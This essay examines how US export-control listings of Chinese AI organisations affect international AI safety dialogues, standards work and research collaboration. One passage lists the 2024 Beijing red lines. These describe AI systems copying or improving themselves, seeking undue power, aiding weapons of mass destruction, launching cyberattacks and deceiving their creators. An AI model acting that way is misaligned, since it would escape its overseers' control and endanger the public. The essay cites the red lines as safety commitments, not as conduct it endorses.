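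On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the main American pledge of the year, an agreement with President Trump on frontier models. According to *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), published on the Chinese state broadcaster's site 央广网, companies are to set up internal controls, a team to run them, independent outside reviews and oversight by a board committee. They are also to watch for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities.

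This is close in substance to what Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised in Seoul, and it is equally voluntary. But all the signatories the broadcaster named lead American companies, and there is no sign that anyone from a Chinese company was invited. The companies plan to meet regularly to develop common standards, so Chinese developers may miss discussions that matter more than the signatures.

Chinese companies might not have accepted an invitation anyway. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a worldwide effort to pace frontier development that he said would require cooperation with China. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quoted Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia, who said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. Su attributed this to Beijing's view of AI as a core part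 of its sovereignty. Su is an outside analyst and was describing the government's position, not a company's. A Chinese developer would still take a risk by defying that position, and removing Zhipu from the Entity List would not change the position.

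## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a listed host of safety dialogues

In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted a meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI development. A year later, BIS put the academy on the Entity List.

The academy is a state-backed research institute founded in 2018. It builds its own AI models and releases them openly. According to Jiang's *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools*, several researchers from its Wudao project, which produced China's first large language model, went on to lead AI start-ups. The academy also runs a large AI conference in Beijing every June.

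### The listing and the academy's reply

The listing took effect on 25 March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that it added the academy and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology because both had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". They were among 80 organisations that BIS added that day, according to its *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

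This accusation is more specific than the one against Zhipu, which BIS did not accuse of seeking American goods or of working for defence purposes. But BIS again named no model, purchase or military customer. BIS accused the two organisations together, so it is unclear whether the academy itself worked on chips. Their listed addresses are on the same floor of the same building.

The academy faces the same licence requirement and presumption of denial as Zhipu. Its entry also has the Footnote 4 designation for foreign-made goods, which Zhipu's lacks. The designation makes it harder for the academy to buy chips but has little effect on conversations about AI risk.

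According to Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*, the academy called the decision a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it. It described itself as a non-governmental, non-profit institution whose results were open to the world, and said the listing had seriously undermined open cooperation on AI. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* quotes it as saying that the decision had no factual basis. "Non-governmental" overstates the academy's independence, since Beijing's mayor helped to open its conference ten weeks later, but ties to a city government are not evidence of military work.

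According to *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), the academy also pointed out that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. Zhipu had not mentioned its Seoul signature when it was listed two months earlier. The academy evidently thought its safety work would count in its favour, at least with the public.

Some outside observers shared its concern about cooperation. In April, The Wire China (2025) predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. The safety dialogues the academy had already hosted suggest what the US government was putting at risk.

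### The Beijing dialogue of March 2024

The academy's conference was already a place to discuss AI risk with Chinese researchers in June 2023. According to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*, that year's event paid particular attention to risks and ethics, and its speakers included Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark. More than 200 people took part, some of them online.

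Four months later, Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and two scientists at Tsinghua, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. These are closed meetings at which leading scientists and governance experts agree on a joint public statement. The first was at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and the second was in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI, hosted the Beijing meeting in partnership with the academy, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

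Twenty-four people signed the statement, eleven of them from outside mainland China. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton were among the Western signatories. The Chinese signatories included Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, three of the academy's leaders, Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research. The two company representatives had not previously expressed major concerns about the risks of frontier AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

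The signatories agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself autonomously
- seek to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- deceive its creators about the likelihood that it would cross one of the other lines

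As Silicon UK reported it, the wording on cyberattacks and deception is narrower than a general ban on hacking or lying. To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted governments to require developers to register training runs above a certain size. They also called for tests to detect when a model is close to crossing a red line, and for developers and funders to spend more than a third of AI research budgets on safety.

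None of this was binding, and AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024) classifies the text as addressed mainly to governments. Still, on the second day of the meeting the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the officials responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers' own account in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

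Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments ten weeks after its chief executive signed the Beijing statement. Both documents rest on a similar idea, that developers should not accept certain risks. The dialogue may have helped persuade the company, or Zhipu may have sent its chief executive because it was already interested. The academy had brought a Chinese developer together with the Western scientists who cared most about such promises.

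### Conference speakers since the listing

Foreign scientists continued to speak at the academy's conference. Bengio and Richard Sutton gave keynote speeches at the 2025 event, which opened on 6 June, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). Both work at Canadian universities and have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The newspaper did not report whether they came to Beijing or spoke by video.

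Even if both spoke by video, that would not show that the listing had kept them away. A scientist in Alberta has many reasons not to fly to China for a single talk, and Sutton also appeared by video that September at a different conference in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global voices gather in Shanghai as Inclusion Conference opens* (2025).

The 2026 conference provides clearer evidence. Whitfield Diffie, the American cryptographer and Turing Award winner, attended in person and spoke about security and trust in AI agents, according to the academy's press release, which Barchart (2026) published. Andrew Barto, an American pioneer of reinforcement learning, also gave a keynote, though the release does not specify whether he did so in person or remotely. The academy reported more than 10,000 people at the venue and over 5 million viewers online. It had an interest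 in making the event look international, but would have had little to gain from inventing Diffie's presence before such an audience.

So the listing did not stop a prominent American from appearing at an academy event. Its effect on less prominent people is harder to judge. A famous scientist giving a public talk takes little legal risk and may not need anyone's permission, but an engineer at an American AI company probably needs it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been a keynote speaker for the academy, but neither the Beijing newspaper's account of 2025 nor the academy's release on 2026 names a keynote speaker from OpenAI. However, OpenAI was already blocking Chinese users before the listing, so its staff had other reasons to stay away.

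The June 2024 conference, the last before the listing, would be the best baseline. LF AI & Data (2024), an open-source foundation, described researchers and industry pioneers from across the globe at that event, but its description is too general for a comparison. A comparison would require sorting the foreign speakers from 2024, 2025 and 2026 by employer and by whether they attended in person. A drop among employees of American companies and universities, with no similar drop at other Chinese conferences, would suggest that the listing had an effect.

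### Who hosted the later dialogues

The academy has not co-hosted another round of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The table shows the Safe AI Forum's partners and the academy leaders who signed each statement.

| Round | Partner | Signatories from the academy |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | None named | Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan |
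| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | None |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Unclear |

The listing is not a good explanation for the change of host. The organisers had already moved to Venice with a different partner six months before the listing, and they have never used the same partner twice. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that the July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai took place alongside the World AI Conference, which was an obvious attraction of the city. No organiser is known to have cited the listing as a reason for choosing another host.

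The absence of the academy's leaders from the Shanghai statement is more suggestive. At least one of them had signed each of the first three statements, including the two from meetings the academy didn't host. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories for the Shanghai statement, none of them from the academy or from Zhipu, whose chief scientist had signed in Venice. A co-founder of StepFun represented the Chinese model developers in Shanghai instead. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, signed both the Venice and Shanghai statements.

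This could still be ordinary turnover. Twelve people from mainland China signed in Venice, and six of them did not sign in Shanghai. Three of the six were from the academy and Zhipu. The other three were from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. If the six had dropped out at random, there would have been about a 9% chance that they included all three people from the academy and Zhipu (6/12 × 5/11 × 4/10). The pattern is weaker evidence than this figure suggests, because the academy's two leaders probably didn't decide independently.

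The listing could have produced this result in several ways. The organisers may not have invited people from listed organisations, American participants may have objected to them, or the academy may have declined out of resentment. Its leaders may also have attended without signing. The organisers know which of these happened, and a short explanation from them would be better evidence than any calculation from the signatures.

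The dialogues continued without the academy. In Shanghai, the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives, so other hosts could provide the access that had made the Beijing meeting valuable. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum's chief executive, Fynn Heide, took a delegation to Tsinghua University in Beijing to discuss AI safety, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

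In October 2025, former officials and experts from the United States and China spent four days in Beijing discussing semiconductors and other digital issues off the record. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) names the China-U.S. Green Fund as the Chinese co-convenor. This was the eighth meeting in a separate series, so it had not moved from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but it shows that closed talks in Beijing remained possible with another host.

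### Papers, funding and partnerships

No joint paper, grant or partnership is publicly known to have ended because of the academy's listing. That is weak evidence that none did, because universities rarely announce that they have dropped a collaboration. There would also be no public record of projects that were never proposed because of the listing.

At least one foreign technical partnership continued in the first few months after the academy was listed. The PyTorch project, which develops open-source software that many researchers use to build AI models, held an in-person event in China on 7 June 2025, the day after the academy's conference opened. The event's schedule linked to the conference's website for registration, and the academy's chief engineer, Yonghua Lin, gave a keynote about running large models on any AI chip (PyTorch, 2025). The subject was close to the American government's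 concerns, but the software was open-source and therefore outside the EAR.

The academy had also been an associate member of LF AI & Data before the listing and had provided a forum for the foundation's Chinese community at the 2024 conference. It is unclear whether that membership continued.

The academy's published work still reached readers and users abroad. By its own count, people had downloaded its models nearly 600 million times when BIS listed it and more than a billion times by June 2026. In the year before that conference, it published research on one of its models in *Nature* and joint work with Tsinghua in the American journal *Science*. Neither paper was about safety, but they show that a listed institute can still publish in leading Western journals, and it could publish safety research there too.

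### Why a listed host is different from a listed guest

The organisers of a dialogue can leave out an organisation that BIS has listed, unless it is the host. The host helps draw up the guest list, receives documents in advance and usually has its own staff in the room, so everyone who attends has to deal with it.

The law places few requirements on guests who keep to public talks, policy and published work. But on the first day in Beijing, participants shared their AI safety research agendas, and someone describing an agenda could easily go into the details of an unfinished method. If the academy had been on the Entity List at the time, explaining those details to its staff could have been an unlicensed export.

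Employers' rules are probably a bigger obstacle. A check like Harvard's, which looks at organisers and sponsors, might miss a listed participant, but a listed host is named on the invitation. Berkeley Lab would normally decline such an invitation. At least four of the Beijing signatories worked for American universities or non-profits, so a single listing could have led several institutions to review the same two-day meeting, each with its own lawyers and standard of acceptable risk.

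Such a dialogue depends on a few well-known people. If two or three withdraw, the others may doubt that the meeting is worth the journey, even if their own countries' laws don't restrict contact with the academy. The organisers have American ties, so they also have reason to be cautious.

Organisers can avoid most of this by choosing a different host and inviting the academy's scientists as guests, as they did in Venice. Participants would still have to be careful about unpublished technical work, but their employers would no longer have to approve a visit to a listed institute. The academy would lose some prestige, but the dialogue would keep its scientists, who build models and know many of China's other developers. The Shanghai signatures suggest that these scientists may now be absent even as guests, which would be a greater loss than the change of host.

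That loss would matter more as the dialogues become more technical. The 2024 red lines were mostly principles that anyone could discuss without raising export law issues. The London statement, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, calls for better tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also asks governments and industry to share indicators of AI-enabled cyber threats across borders, and calls arrangements among the leading AI jurisdictions essential. Scientists at a listed institute can endorse that proposal, but American participants may need a licence to carry it out with them.

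## Earlier listings: Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime and a police forensic institute

The listings of Zhipu and the Beijing academy are less than two years old, and many of their effects on safety work would be hard to see from outside. Older listings have a longer record. In 2019 and 2020, BIS listed the telecommunications company Huawei, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the image-recognition company SenseTime and a Chinese police forensic institute. Each listing put useful contact at risk, and in two cases the US government later changed its restrictions to restore some of that contact.

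### IEEE's ban on Huawei reviewers

BIS added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the list on 16 May 2019. On 29 May IEEE, the engineering association, announced that Huawei employees could no longer take part in certain activities not generally open to the public, including parts of peer review and editing, according to Converge Digest (2019). They could still be members, submit papers and speak at conferences. IEEE's rules are now much looser, and staff of listed organisations can take part in most of its work.

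IEEE had some reason to worry, because reviewers read unpublished manuscripts, and a Huawei engineer reviewing an American author's paper might see technology that the author could not have sent to Huawei directly. But the EAR already treated manuscripts under review as published. RICentral's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* quotes IEEE as saying that it had only wanted to protect its volunteers and members from legal risk.

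The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), another American body, develops technical standards for the internet and kept its practices unchanged under the same rules. IETF Administration LLC, the company that runs it, wrote on 30 May in *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019) that it had consulted lawyers and saw no need for changes, citing the exclusion for published information. IEEE's lawyers had seen a risk of prosecution, though the IETF had the easier case because it works in public and IEEE's reviewers work in confidence.

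Chinese researchers objected at once. SiliconIndia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reported that the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, and RCR Wireless News' *As IEEE enters U.S/Huawei fray, Chinese editorial board member resigns* reported that a Chinese editorial board member had resigned. IEEE asked the Commerce Department how far the restrictions applied to its publications. Dou's (2019) *US Science Publisher IEEE Lifts Ban on Huawei Staff Peer-Reviewing Papers* reported that IEEE lifted the ban on 2 June after getting an answer. The regulations had not changed in those four days, so IEEE had clearly over-complied.

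IEEE lifted its restriction quickly for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI safety. It had announced a general rule, so thousands of members knew about it and could complain. It was also large enough to get a prompt answer from the Commerce Department. When a lawyer at an AI company advises an engineer to skip a workshop with Zhipu, nobody announces it, so others can't protest, and the organisers may never learn why the engineer declined.

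The clarification also left out the private contact that matters most for safety work, such as closed dialogues and exchanges of unpublished test results. The revised guidance from IEEE (2019) allows employees of listed organisations to edit and review papers, attend open conferences and help to plan them, among other things. For private conversations outside open sessions and the publication process, it tells people to consult their own lawyers.

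### The same mistake at an AI conference

A similar episode directly involved AI researchers in March 2026, when NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, published a policy that would have banned papers from researchers at any organisation under US sanctions. It withdrew the policy on 27 March, soon after China's largest federation for technology professionals announced a boycott, as Baptista reported for Reuters.

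NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers for its handbook's link to a government sanctions tool that covered many more organisations than the conference was obliged to exclude. The corrected policy, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only people and organisations on the Treasury's main financial sanctions list, and their representatives and affiliates. An Entity List entry alone therefore doesn't stop a researcher from submitting a paper.

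NeurIPS corrected its mistake within four days, about as fast as IEEE had, but The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that the fallout had persisted after the apology. The China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation had withdrawn funding for Chinese scientists who wanted to attend NeurIPS, and some scientists had turned down invitations to help oversee peer review.

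This matters for safety because researchers present a lot of safety work at conferences like NeurIPS, and open conferences are the form of contact that export law protects best. If Chinese researchers stay away, that contact is lost even though no American rule requires it. NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, and Chinese attendance should give some idea of how long the damage has lasted.

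### The exception for technical standards

Huawei's listing also caused a problem that developed more slowly, in the bodies that write technical standards. Competing companies send engineers to these bodies to propose designs, criticise each other's proposals and agree on a common version, so that one company's phone works on another's network. Huawei took part in many of them, so an American engineer who explained an unpublished design to defend it might be releasing technology to a listed company.

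Four days after listing Huawei, BIS issued a temporary licence that covered work on 5G standards. In August 2019 it posted an advisory opinion on how the exclusion for published information applied to standards work. Companies and standards bodies kept asking what they were allowed to do. The exclusion helped bodies that worked in the open, but people still had to decide whether each meeting and document qualified.

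In June 2020, with BIS's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), the agency withdrew the opinion and wrote an exception into the 93 entries covering Huawei and its 114 listed foreign affiliates. It let people release technology to members of a standards organisation without a licence, provided that:

- the technology was on no control list, or on one only for anti-terrorism reasons
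- the purpose was to develop or revise a standard
- the organisation met the US government's definition of a voluntary consensus standards body

The exception covered low-level technology that a company could have shown Huawei freely before the listing. It did not cover software or commercial dealings, and the technology stayed subject to the EAR, so companies still had to keep records.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* explains that the government did not want Huawei's listing to stop American companies from contributing to standards. It names AI among the technologies that standards would shape. BIS referred to questions and concerns from industry but gave no count of missed meetings or withdrawn proposals, so it is less clear how often American engineers had stayed silent.

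Under the first version of the exception, an American engineer could discuss a design with Huawei but might still need a licence if someone from a less prominent listed company was in the same room. That August, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) asked BIS to extend the exception to all listed organisations. BIS did so two years later, acknowledging in its summary of the new rule that companies did not know which other listed organisations took part in standards bodies.

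| Date | What BIS did | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Issued a temporary licence for Huawei | Work on 5G standards, at first for 90 days |
| June 2020 | Wrote an exception into Huawei's entries | Low-level technology released to develop a standard |
| September 2022 | Extended the exception to every listed organisation | Low-level technology and some software, defined by the activity instead of the type of body |
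| July 2024 | Took some standards work out of the EAR altogether | Certain technology and software released for standards work |

The 2022 exception lifted only the licence requirements that came from the Entity List. Fenwick's *US Commerce Department Authorizes Release of Certain Technology and Software* pointed out that restrictions based on the destination country or the recipient's intended use of the technology stayed in place. The 2024 rule went further by placing material outside the EAR, where no exception is needed. *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024), from the law firm Wiley, attributes the change partly to private-sector advice.

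These rules should already help some AI safety work. They no longer apply only to Huawei, so an American engineer and Zhipu's staff can probably discuss suitable unpublished material while developing a formal standard for testing AI models. The rules would not protect them if they were only comparing test results, even if they exchanged the same documents.

The government had a competitive motive for allowing standards work that is missing from most safety work. If American engineers stay out of a standards meeting, Huawei and others will write the standard without them, and American companies may have to build products around a competitor's design. "The United States will not cede leadership in global innovation," Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said of the 2020 rule. An American developer that avoids Zhipu's safety team doesn't lose a vote on a standard or access to a market, so it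 has little reason to lobby for an exception. Even with industry pressing for the standards exception, BIS took 13 months to write the first version and more than three years to extend it to everyone on the list.

Safety work may also involve more sensitive material. A description of how to get a model to help with a cyberattack could be useful to an attacker, which is seldom true of a proposal for connecting phones to a network. This would make it harder for officials to decide what a safety exception should cover.

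### What MIT did about iFlytek and SenseTime

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had research partnerships with iFlytek and SenseTime when BIS listed them in October 2019. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory had signed a five-year agreement with iFlytek in June 2018, covering AI, language processing and human-computer interaction, according to MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*. The university had said its work with SenseTime aimed to confront some of the world's greatest challenges.

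The US government listed the companies for alleged complicity in human rights violations in Xinjiang, a region of western China with a large Muslim population. MIT said it would review its relationships with all the newly listed organisations (TechNode, 2019). The review included its partnership with SenseTime (Bloomberg, *Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists Company*, 2019). MIT is not known to have announced a decision on that partnership.

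MIT ended its five-year agreement with iFlytek in February 2020, after about 20 months. The Washington Times (2020), citing a Wired report, attributed the decision to a review under tighter guidelines for accepting money from Chinese companies. Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, said the university took both security threats and human rights issues seriously. Some students and staff had opposed the partnership.

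It is hard to say how much of this the listing caused. In April 2019, a month before BIS listed Huawei, MIT announced that it would cut ties with Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, so it evidently didn't need a listing to end a partnership. Criticism of iFlytek was also public well before October. In June, Reuters' *Risky partner* (2019) described human rights activists' concerns about technology that identifies people by their voices. Reuters found no evidence that American universities had directly helped to create iFlytek's technology or had intended their work for use in Xinjiang.

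The listing prompted MIT to review both companies and made the accusation against them official. Export law probably didn't force the outcome, because it excludes fundamental research. Most likely, human rights and security concerns had already put the iFlytek partnership in doubt, and the listing made it harder to defend. The effects of the listing and the human rights concerns are hard to separate fully, since BIS listed the companies because of those concerns.

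BIS accused Zhipu of helping to modernise China's military, but Zhipu has not faced a campaign over Xinjiang comparable to the one against iFlytek. A university might therefore feel less moral pressure to avoid Zhipu. But MIT gave up its partnership with iFlytek even though it brought research money. A joint paper on AI safety with Zhipu may bring none, so a university could easily give it up.

American universities may soon have less choice about working with listed organisations. In July, Tang (2026) reported in *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation* that the National Science Foundation, a major US funder of research, intended to ban cooperation with them on projects it funds. The ban was to start in October 2026, with fiscal year 2027, and cover both the Entity List and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It would therefore affect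 Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as well as Zhipu. Tang, writing in a Chinese state newspaper, expected it to discourage American academics from working with China generally.

### Measuring the loss of collaboration

Finding out whether listings usually reduce collaboration requires comparing many listed organisations with similar unlisted ones, rather than looking only at MIT. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), makes this comparison using patents.

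They searched a worldwide patent database for Chinese companies on the Entity List and identified 182, counting subsidiaries and affiliates. For their main estimates they used companies that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019. They matched these with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patent histories, and compared how the two groups changed after the listings. The number of inventors from the United States per patent fell by 0.115 more at the listed companies than at their matches.

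That is a large effect, because the sample average was about 0.11 American inventors per patent. Listed companies may have started well above that average, so the drop doesn't mean that collaboration fell to zero. The number of European inventors per patent fell by 0.041. Cao and colleagues suggest that listed companies turned to Japan, South Korea and other advanced Asian economies instead, but the average increase there was too small to distinguish from chance.

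The companies also produced about 10% fewer patents, or 14% fewer after adjusting for quality. The decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. That fits the idea that losing American collaborators hurt their research, although these companies may also have depended more on American equipment and software.

At unlisted Chinese companies in the same technical fields, the number of American inventors per patent fell by only 0.025, which could be chance. On average, a listing seems to have hurt collaboration mainly at the companies BIS named. However, collaboration did decline at unlisted companies that had worked with Americans before.

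There are two reasons for caution about the main estimate. First, Cao and colleagues matched companies on their patent histories but not on their earlier American ties. If the listed companies had more of those ties, they would have lost more American partners as relations worsened after 2018, even without being listed. Second, an inventor living in the United States may work for the Chinese company's own American office, so some of the fall could reflect companies closing their laboratories there rather than outside partners leaving.

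Research papers are closer to safety work than patents are. *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) covers 361,573 papers from seven Chinese universities that have historical ties to the defence industry and were all on the Entity List by the end of 2020. The number of papers written with American institutions rose from 2007 to 2019 and then fell. The number written with institutions in other countries kept rising, so the pandemic is unlikely to fully explain the fall.

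Lu and Xiao did not compare the seven universities with similar unlisted ones, and they say they have not yet measured a causal effect. Their explanation also includes visa refusals for students and staff from these universities. A listing could explain a fall in American papers alone, but so could almost any American restriction on Chinese science.

In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, one of several such restrictions in those years. It was a campaign against trade-secret theft and economic espionage, but it also made research with China harder. Two papers describe effects that did not depend on anyone being on the Entity List. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the initiative reduced the first group's yearly citations by 6%. *Building a Wall Around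 Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that rising tensions made ethnically Chinese students 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes.

These studies indicate that a listing probably reduces technical collaboration with Americans, though by how much is still uncertain. They provide much less evidence about safety dialogues. The work behind a patent often involves unpublished technology, so a listing could sharply reduce joint engineering while barely affecting discussions of AI risk.

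### The forensic institute and fentanyl

The Institute of Forensic Science belongs to China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police. BIS listed it in 2020 over alleged abuses against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics* (Yu, 2023) reports that the entry included the address of China's National Narcotics Laboratory. This unintentionally connected the listing to fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind a large share of American overdose deaths. Traffickers make much of it from chemicals produced in China, so the US government wanted the Chinese police to help stop the supply.

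Chinese officials argued that the United States could not sanction the institute and its drug laboratory and still expect help with fentanyl. American officials eventually accepted that the listing was "a barrier to achieving cooperation", as one described it in *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023).

The barrier was mostly political. The listing didn't forbid American drug agents from meeting Chinese police or exchanging names of suspected traffickers, and it hadn't ended cooperation by itself. China suspended counternarcotics talks with the United States in August 2022, more than two years after the listing, in response to then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The listing gave China a grievance it could raise when the United States wanted to resume the talks.

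BIS removed the institute on 16 November 2023, a day after a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, as Caixin's *U.S. Removes China Security Ministry Institute From Export Blacklist* (2023) noted. BIS's rule, *Entity List Removal* (2023), states only that the committee reviewed a proposal and decided to remove the institute, which required a unanimous vote. It does not mention fentanyl, the summit or any change in the institute's conduct.

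In return, the United States got talks and some action. The two governments had been negotiating a working group on synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and it first met in Beijing in January 2024. That September, China put controls on three chemicals used to make fentanyl. It is impossible to say how much of this the removal led to, because it was part of a wider improvement in relations and China might have taken some of the steps anyway.

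Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the removal in Yu's article as Washington correcting its errors, and Beijing did not present it as a favour it had to repay. *Two Chinese institutes removed from US 'Entity List'* (Yang, 2023) reports that China's narcotics commission counted two removals, the institute and the laboratory.

In December 2023, four Republican senators asked the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to put the institute back on the list, arguing that its removal would only embolden China's government. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab* (2023) names J.D. Vance, now the vice president, among them. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, the senators accused the administration of giving the Chinese Communist Party a victory on the world stage and blamed Biden's border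 policies for the fentanyl crisis.

The senators had identified a real danger, although part of their letter was ordinary party politics. If the United States lifts a listing because China has withheld cooperation, China has a reason to withhold it again. A human rights listing also loses some of its force if the government drops it without evidence that the abuse has stopped. But in three and a half years the listing had not visibly helped people in Xinjiang, and fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year.

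The episode shows that all the departments on the committee can agree to remove a Chinese organisation when the President wants something from Beijing. They would probably be less likely to do this for Zhipu. Fentanyl deaths put constant pressure on American politicians, and China's police could offer specific help. The harm that safety cooperation with Zhipu might prevent is mostly in the future, and officials could not easily point to lives saved.

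The institute was also part of the ministry whose help the United States needed. Zhipu is one company among many, and the Chinese government can discuss AI risk through its own ministries and research institutes while Zhipu stays on the list. China is not known to have made such talks conditional on Zhipu's removal. If it did, American officials would have to decide whether the listing was really obstructing the talks or whether China was using it as a bargaining chip, as it had used the forensic institute's listing.

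## DeepSeek and the listings Washington postponed

The US government took the forensic institute off the Entity List because it wanted Beijing's help. Two years later, it held back new listings to protect a trade truce with Beijing.

DeepSeek is the Chinese AI developer whose low-cost model startled the American technology industry in January 2025. On 16 June 2026, Reuters reported that in 2025 the interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the Commerce Department had not listed them. Such an approval normally leads to a listing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). BIS had still not listed DeepSeek in early December 2026, so Americans could deal with it under the same rules as with other unlisted Chinese developers.

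### The case against DeepSeek

A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, according to Stan. That is a more direct charge than the one BIS made against Zhipu.

The public evidence against DeepSeek is also somewhat stronger, because its name appears in Chinese military procurement records. As with Zhipu, though, the military could use DeepSeek's open-weight models without the company's involvement.

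BIS has so far listed Zhipu but not DeepSeek, even though the public case against DeepSeek is stronger. Secret evidence could explain this, but timing is a simpler explanation. The Biden administration listed Zhipu in its last week in office and did not have to manage the consequences. The Trump administration had to decide about DeepSeek in the year it fought a trade war with China and then negotiated a truce.

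### Why the listings stopped

One of Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies because doing so could worsen trade tensions. A Chinese account of the Reuters report, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), adds that the approved companies include makers of advanced chips and chip-manufacturing equipment, as well as AI developers. BIS did not answer Reuters' question directly, saying only that it regularly uses many tools, including the Entity List, against bad actors.

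By the time of the report, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the longest gap in more than a decade. Some American analysts thought the gap showed that the administration could no longer act against threats that export controls could have reduced.

The administration had a practical reason to be careful. China controls critical minerals that defence contractors, carmakers and chip manufacturers need, and it could quickly do damage by withholding them. The benefit of listing DeepSeek is less certain, because US chip controls already restrict what any Chinese developer can buy.

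According to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian repeated that China opposes the abuse of the Entity List and urged the United States to stop using trade and technology as weapons. He offered nothing in return for the reported pause, but Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor quoted in the article, called it a positive signal for relations. The article doesn't mention AI safety, and none of the reported reasons for the delay concerns how safely DeepSeek develops its models.

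### DeepSeek's safety contacts

The available evidence suggests that DeepSeek has less safety contact than Zhipu. If a listing deters such contact, DeepSeek should have more, other things being equal.

| | Zhipu | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Listed since January 2025 | Committee approval in 2025, no listing |
| Seoul commitments | Signed in May 2024 | Not signed |
| Chinese commitments of December 2024 | Signed | Signed |
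| Published safety framework | None | None |
| Future of Life Institute's survey | Answered all three editions since the listing | Did not answer the last two |
| Testing by CAISI | On published weights, without the company's API | On published weights, without the company's API |
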